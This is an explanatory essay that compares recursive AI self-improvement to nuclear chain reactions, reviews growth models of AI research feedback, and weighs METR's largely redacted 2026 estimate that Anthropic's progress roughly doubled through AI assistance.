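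*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a test that falls between these. Each system must help produce a successor that can make the next comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and such gains must continue from one system to the next. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the process can run through people, laboratories and computers, so it need not involve a program that rewrites its own code. A growing share of research done by AI does not prove that the process sustains itself.

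The two economists behind the METR note also wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with seven others (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The paper avoids the term and instead examines "self-sustaining acceleration". This means that AI systems are enough to make AI progress speed up even if nothing else grows, including the number of human researchers and the computing power (compute) for training new systems.

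The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. But it would not follow if each improvement were so much harder to find than the last that even the improved machines took longer to find it.

### A growth model with one variable

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay by Toby Ord, explains how researchers adapt a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of compute, and let L be the research effort. Then

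growth rate of A = constant × L^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. It is normally at most one, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's efforts. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A, and

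growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The doublings get faster if λ is greater than β, that is, if the returns parameter, r = λ ÷ β, is above one. Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β, which passes one at the same point.

The table assumes that β is one and that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
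|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 years | 6.5 years | 30.3 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 0.81 years | 0.15 years | 4.7 years |

At an r of 1.3, infinitely many doublings would fit into 1 ÷ (1 − 0.812), or about 5.3 years. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Researchers typically assume that the model stops matching reality before then.

With β at one, an r of 1.3 also requires a λ of 1.3, above the normal maximum. A λ that high could still make sense if better software makes AI researchers cleverer as well as more numerous, so that effort rises faster than A. r determines only whether the doublings speed up, not by how much. If λ is 0.4, an r of 1.3 makes each doubling 0.94 times as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would take about 16 years in total.

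### Why r does not behave like k

A nuclear reaction with k below one dies out unless an outside source supplies neutrons, but progress with r below one slows without ever stopping. At an r of 0.7, the ten doublings still happen, over 30 years. Progress continues because a discovery remains available to everyone who comes later, whereas a nucleus uses up the neutron it absorbs.

Small differences in r around one also matter much less in this model than in a pile. Ten doublings take 11.7 years at an r of 0.95 and 8.6 years at 1.05, with no abrupt change in between.

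A pile would look just as undramatic over so few steps. After ten generations, a k of 1.001 gives only 2 per cent more neutrons than a k of 0.999. The gap becomes enormous because prompt neutrons in graphite go through hundreds of generations a second. A small change in feedback would affect AI research as abruptly only if the research also went through many cycles in a short time. Yudkowsky's two values of k therefore illustrate well what feedback can do, but they are weak evidence that AI research would behave the same way.

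Progress could still be fast below the threshold. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* treats the speed-up when AI first takes over the research as a separate parameter from r. Suppose that human researchers would have doubled software efficiency every year, and that automation at first makes progress ten times as fast, a figure chosen only for illustration. With an r of 0.7 and a β of one, the first doubling takes a tenth of a year and each later one takes 1.23 times as long as the one before.

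Software would then double in efficiency nearly six times in the first year, instead of once, making it about 54 times as efficient. The pace would stay above one doubling a year for almost four years, producing about eleven doublings in total, which would have taken human researchers eleven years. Someone who knew only that r was 0.7 might correctly predict that the feedback would eventually die out, but fail to predict those four years of much faster progress.

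### Following each link in the loop

The simple model assumes that research effort rises in step with software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption and measure each link separately by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one per cent.

Better algorithms affect the discovery of further algorithms in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI systems more capable, which lets those systems do more of the research. To get the strength of the second path, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along it. Progress accelerates by itself if

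direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1

If the total is exactly one, growth is exponential, and if it is below one, the growth rate falls. In the simple model the direct effect is 1 − β and the product in brackets is λ, so the total exceeds one when λ is greater than β, which is the same condition as before.

The elasticities can change as AI improves. Research might run short of human judgement, data, or chips for experiments. Some parts of the work may also improve much faster than others. Suppose training a system involves two processes that each use half the compute. If AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient and leaves the other alone, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think AI could rapidly get better at improving algorithms without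 getting much better at most other work.

The two economists roughly calculate that the feedback has so far been too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but is getting stronger. The METR note adds that the evidence is not overwhelming for any of the possible bottlenecks, so the economists cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### A reproduction number for AI research

The closest counterpart to k comes from Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. He defines a reproduction number for AI research:

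R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here a measures how much an improvement in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment to reach the next system, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If capability is the logarithm of A, then χ × a = λ and σ = β in the simple growth model, so R = r.

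In Burtsev's model, small extra gains in capability correspond to neutrons. If R is above one, an extra gain leads to a larger one in later cycles, and if R is below one, its effect fades while ordinary progress continues. This partly answers the objection about the number of variables, because R now describes the research system and the extra gains are the quantity that multiplies. But R can change as capability grows, whereas adding neutrons to a pile does not by itself change k.

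In this model, hiring more researchers or buying more chips can speed up progress without changing R, as a stronger neutron source raises the count in a pile without changing k. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that R is above one. R can also pass one before anybody notices an acceleration because, as in a pile, growth just above the threshold is slow.

Delays also limit the growth, as delayed neutrons did in Chicago. An extra gain takes at least ln 2 ÷ ln R cycles to double. At an R of 1.2, that is 3.8 cycles, or nearly two years if an improvement takes six months to reach the next system and start helping with research.

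The threshold also applies to the whole system, as it does in a pile, where no single lump of uranium is critical. Suppose that each gain at either of two rival laboratories leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large there and 0.5 times as large at the other. Each laboratory alone has an R of 0.6, which is below the threshold, but R for the pair is 1.1.

One difference is that R tends to fall as the remaining improvements get harder, so a period of self-amplifying progress can end on its own. Burtsev offers his scenarios as demonstrations, not forecasts. He notes that existing tests of AI research do not yet show how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later development, which we would need to know to estimate R.

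### Software, chips and the length of a cycle

AI could also improve the hardware it runs on. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops and gives what it calls very rough odds that each would accelerate on its own once AI automated it.

| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance of accelerating alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves software | About three months to train a new system | About 50% |
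| AI designs better chips | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | About 65% |
| AI and robots make more chips | Years to build factories | About 80% |

The loops with longer delays are more likely to accelerate. For chip production, the argument is that doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, so any improvement in the robots pushes the return above one. Software and chip design together have about a 75 per cent chance of accelerating, and all three loops together about 90 per cent. These odds leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. If they are roughly right, AI progress could still sustain its own acceleration with an r below one for software, but the acceleration would have to wait for better chips or new factories.

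The length of a cycle also limits how long the growth model can hold. In the example with an r of 1.3, the eighth doubling takes 2.8 months, less than it now takes to train a new system. Ord proves that infinitely many doublings can happen in a finite time only if the cycle time shrinks towards zero fast enough. He thinks this is very unlikely, because every kind of improvement probably needs some minimum time.

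Even with a minimum cycle time, growth can be faster than exponential, because each cycle may bring a larger gain than the last. Ord finds it quite plausible that progress would speed up while AI is shortening the cycles, continue for a while at a high but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

### Lambert's case for friction

Nathan Lambert expects AI progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, he says recursive self-improvement requires that AI systems can keep improving themselves, with each improvement leading to a bigger one and without the process losing efficiency. He accepts that AI is becoming central to AI research but thinks friction will prevent these conditions from holding.

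One source of friction is that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) are good at optimising a single measure, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert recalls that automated machine learning caused excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but never changed his job. He also expects political struggles over who gets compute, because companies will not hand billions of dollars' worth of it to AI systems working alone.

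His most general argument is that each additional agent helps less. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can make use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 tasks a day. He cites Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that workers cannot share limits how much extra workers can speed it up. If only 90 per cent of a research project can be divided among agents, even 10,000 agents make it only about ten times as fast.

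Friction can bring exponential growth closer to linear only if losses increase as the process grows. A reactor can lose nearly half its neutrons in every generation and still increase its output exponentially. Lambert does claim that more compute and more agents bring more loss and repetition.

The claim is plausible while people have to supply the ideas and check the results. It is weaker if AI systems learn to do both, because the share of the work that limits the speed-up would then shrink. Lambert replies that AI systems will soon have the same problem directing thousands of agents. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from Amdahl's law, because the share of the work that cannot be divided is an input to the law.

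### Estimating r without a theory

Forethought reports an estimate of 1.2 for r in software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6 that includes both rapidly slowing and rapidly accelerating progress.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take efficiency and effort to be tripling every year, so r is ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or one, which is the simple model's threshold. But the estimates of efficiency growth that they cite range from 1.5 times a year, for the main stage of training in small systems, to 10 times a year, for the whole process. With the same growth in effort, r would range from about 0.4 to 2.1. In 1939 the Columbia group's estimates of η ranged only from 1.2 to about 1.5, all above one.

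Even an accurate r would not be enough, because Cunningham and colleagues' full condition multiplies r by two other factors, much as physicists multiplied several factors to get k. One is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency, which they estimate from the effect of extra training compute. The other is how much research effort rises with capability, for which they have almost no evidence. They add that it is not obvious how human researchers, AI systems and experiments combine to produce progress.

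Physicists had poor values for their cross sections too, but they knew what could happen to a neutron, so they knew which quantities to measure. They could also measure the whole product in a small pile and calculate how a larger one would behave. AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate the returns at higher levels of capability from the returns at the present level. According to Ord, whether growth eventually explodes depends on the returns at every later level, so measurements over a limited range are evidence but cannot settle the question.

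Capability is also harder to measure than neutrons, which an experimenter can count. Ord gives the example of chess programs. Their progress looks roughly linear in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, but exponential in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. General measures of AI have the same problem, so whether capability is accelerating can depend on the choice of scale.

Cunningham and colleagues want researchers to track the product of their three factors over time and extrapolate to the point where it reaches one. Fermi similarly extrapolated his ratio to zero, but he could take a new reading from the pile each morning.

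## Which measurements could show self-sustaining AI research approaching?

Before the Chicago pile ran, physicists first measured one component of the reaction, in the neutron counts of 1939, and then a whole system below the threshold for a self-sustaining reaction, in the exponential piles. Most published figures on AI research resemble the neutron counts, because they measure how much code AI writes, how much research it leads or how well it does on set tasks. The closest counterpart to an exponential pile is an estimate of how much faster a whole laboratory progresses because of AI. METR published one for Anthropic in November 2026 and concluded that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. That estimate does not show whether progress would keep accelerating by itself.

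### Code, research and set tasks

Claude, Anthropic's AI system, writes about 80 per cent of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company's bottleneck is now human review of that code. Suppose writing code used to take 40 per cent of researchers' time, and AI now does 80 per cent of that work. Research would go about 1.5 times as fast if the AI's code took people no time, but only 1.2 times as fast if reviewing it took up half the time saved.

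Anthropic's index of September 2026 measures research more broadly. By the company's count, Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. If that 26 per cent took no human time and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true effect could be smaller, because a laboratory may use AI for work that nobody would otherwise have done, or larger, because AI also helps people with the other 74 per cent.

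OpenAI's *Research acceleration* measures how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. The estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

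An agent that succeeds half the time is useful to a researcher who can check its work, but much less useful when it works alone. If a project needed ten tasks in a row and each had a 46 per cent chance of success, the agent would complete all ten about once in 2,400 attempts. Retries would improve those odds if the agent could tell when it had failed.

Jack Clark is more impressed by the length of the tasks AI can complete. His *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that this rose from about 30 seconds of human work for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. He argues that much of what AI researchers do breaks down into tasks of a few hours. This is a good reason to expect AI to take over much of the engineering, but research also requires people to decide which tasks are worth doing and what the results mean.

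Two independent tests suggest that AI agents still struggle with open-ended AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results.

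In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised. The human method teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes, and the agents had never seen it. Their best attempts achieved 15 per cent of its performance gain. The two tests cover only three research problems in total, so they are weak evidence about how often agents would fail elsewhere, but better evidence that agents can succeed at engineering and still fail at discovery.

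### Does a better system make a better improver?

A closer counterpart of η, the number of neutrons uranium releases for each one it absorbs, would measure how much an improvement in AI contributes to further research. It would compare how well the improved system and its predecessor can produce the next improvement.

OpenAI's index of self-improvement measures how well a model can take part in research, including by repairing research systems and running experiments, according to Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese-language survey of the field. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 per cent on the index and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7 per cent. OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks or how it weights them, so despite the index's name, a score of 57.9 per cent does not mean that a model is 57.9 per cent of the way to recursive self-improvement.

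The same survey describes an experiment that came closer. A system called AIDE² ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improved versions of itself. These versions also did better on tasks the system had not seen. Nobody showed that the later versions were better at improving another system. Experimenters could test this by giving the first and seventh versions the same third system to improve, with the same computing budget, and comparing the gains.

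In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) is slightly more positive about the evidence as a whole. He finds that some systems have become better at producing later updates in limited settings, but that no study has yet established reliably accelerating self-improvement. A positive result would remove a possible obstacle, as an η above one did in 1939, but it would not show that a whole laboratory could sustain the process.

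### The missing control

The Columbia tank experiment included a control run with empty cans. An equivalent experiment on AI would have the same people work with and without AI.

METR tested experienced software developers in early 2025 and found that AI made them about 20 per cent slower. It began a larger experiment with newer tools that August, but no longer trusts the data. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many developers now refuse to take part because they do not want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI are presumably the most likely to refuse, so the remaining sample would understate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

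Without a control, researchers have to ask people how much AI helps them, and the answers depend heavily on the question. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants typically said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

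Staff could be 12 times as productive while the laboratory progresses only twice as fast. This would happen if AI made about 55 per cent of the research process 12 times as fast and left the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish, unchanged. People may also overestimate how much AI helps them. When Anthropic cited a staff survey in its February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the survey was small and badly framed, and that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

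OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median researcher would trade 40 per cent of the team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies that agents make each person about 1.67 times as productive, because six people with agents would match ten without. If output grows more slowly than team size, as in the growth model with a λ of 0.4, agents speed up the team's work by a factor of only about 1.23. A trade is harder to exaggerate than a direct estimate of the speed-up, but this one was hypothetical.

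### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR avoided some of these problems by measuring the laboratory's output. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. They had benchmark scores for three unreleased models and figures on computing, staff and algorithmic efficiency. Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale.

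On that index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The figure depends on the analysis, as three accounts of the assessment show: Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*; the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*; and the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

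| Estimate | Pace relative to before | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, with the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Mowshowitz |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without them | about 1.7 | Mowshowitz |
| Other laboratories' models included | 1.4 | Lorica |
| Toby Ord's reading | about 1.4 | Rodriguez |
| Lowest and highest of METR's analyses | 1.1 and 2.9 | Lorica |
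| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3 plausible) | Mowshowitz |

Ord argues that Claude Mythos, one of the models on the steeper part of the line, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, not on the benchmark line. He describes METR's position fairly, but outsiders can't judge whether Ord's objection matters without seeing that evidence.

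METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80 per cent of the present acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, each year AI adds what used to be 0.8 years of progress, and without AI progress would be 1.2 times as fast as before. If progress is 1.4 times as fast, which is Ord's figure, the same share means AI adds about a third of a year's progress each year.

Rodriguez finds the attribution more credible because the acceleration began in October 2025, around the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. However, METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, which weakens the evidence from timing. Of its public claims, METR is most confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

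The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, so the index would not show whether progress on less well-defined work has accelerated by more or by less.

### A pace of two is not a threshold

Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring once AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it wrote in a public document that the acceleration had "not yet" reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that it had exceeded two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In September the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 or more but did not claim a sustained doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July might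 already have crossed the company's threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since said in an IPO filing that it has crossed that threshold.

A factor of two is a sensible trigger for precautions, but a laboratory at 1.97 is in practically the same position as one at 2.03. The research process has no threshold there like the one a pile crosses when k reaches one.

METR's result does not establish self-sustaining acceleration, which would have to continue without growth in staff or compute. Training compute kept growing, though no faster than before, and some of the progress may depend on that growth. Fermi could correct his neutron counts for the pile's increasing size, but nobody has an equally reliable correction for staff and compute.

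A change of slope after October 2025 also has more than one possible explanation. AI may have given research a single large boost, in which case the next year should again bring about as much progress as two years did at the old pace. If the feedback is strong enough to sustain acceleration, the next year should bring more than that, and the year after more again. METR thinks the speed-up may itself be increasing, but one year of data after the change is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

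METR's finding is therefore compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. METR's data are directly relevant to the most uncertain part of that calculation, the effect of AI capability on algorithmic progress. But converting a doubled pace into an elasticity would also require knowing how much capability, staff and compute grew over the same period.

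### Forecasts after the assessment

According to Mowshowitz, METR's result surprised several close followers of the subject, including METR's own team. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong and that the assessment makes superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within one or two years seem much more likely to him. Shlegeris puts the chance that a company will build superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

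The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on automation and expects Claude to lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such forecasts depend on the curve assumed. A straight line from 1 per cent in February 2026 through 26 per cent in August reaches 100 per cent in about February 2028, while exponential growth through the same points reaches it in about November 2026.

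METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop progress over the next 12 months. This supports the faster forecasts, although METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. The *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published at the end of November treats a slowdown as possible too. It notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

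Someone who expects rapid acceleration should become less confident if the index keeps rising at its new rate through 2027 while AI takes over much more of the research, because that would suggest that each further share of automation adds little. A sceptic who accepts Ord's reading should change their mind if the index accelerates again without another unusually large training run. If an agent matched the human training method in Owen and Bye's test, that would weaken the argument that AI can do the engineering but cannot supply the ideas.

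### What independent measurement would need

Nearly all these series come from the companies they describe. METR is more independent than most observers. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. But Anthropic chose what METR could see, withheld a few items as too sensitive, and could redact anything non-public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

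Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says that revealing what drives the speed-up would harm the company commercially and give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Szilard had a similar reason for withholding the graphite measurements. The argument is reasonable for details of training methods but weaker for totals such as the growth of staff and compute, which would help outsiders check the estimate and would tell a rival much less.

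An independent series would have to include unreleased models, because the acceleration is harder to see in the public ones. It would also need tests that the laboratories cannot train on, and ratings by somebody other than the model under study. Repeating the measurements at several laboratories would help show whether Anthropic has accelerated or merely caught up. METR considers catching up a possible reason for the lower figure of 1.4. Cunningham and colleagues have published a list of the data they would like from laboratories, and OpenAI says governments should require companies to track and report indicators of recursive self-improvement.

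Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full assessment, by subpoena if necessary. A less drastic step would be to give a second team the same confidential access and have it estimate the acceleration before seeing METR's estimate. The public would still not see the evidence, but would learn whether two groups that had seen it agreed.
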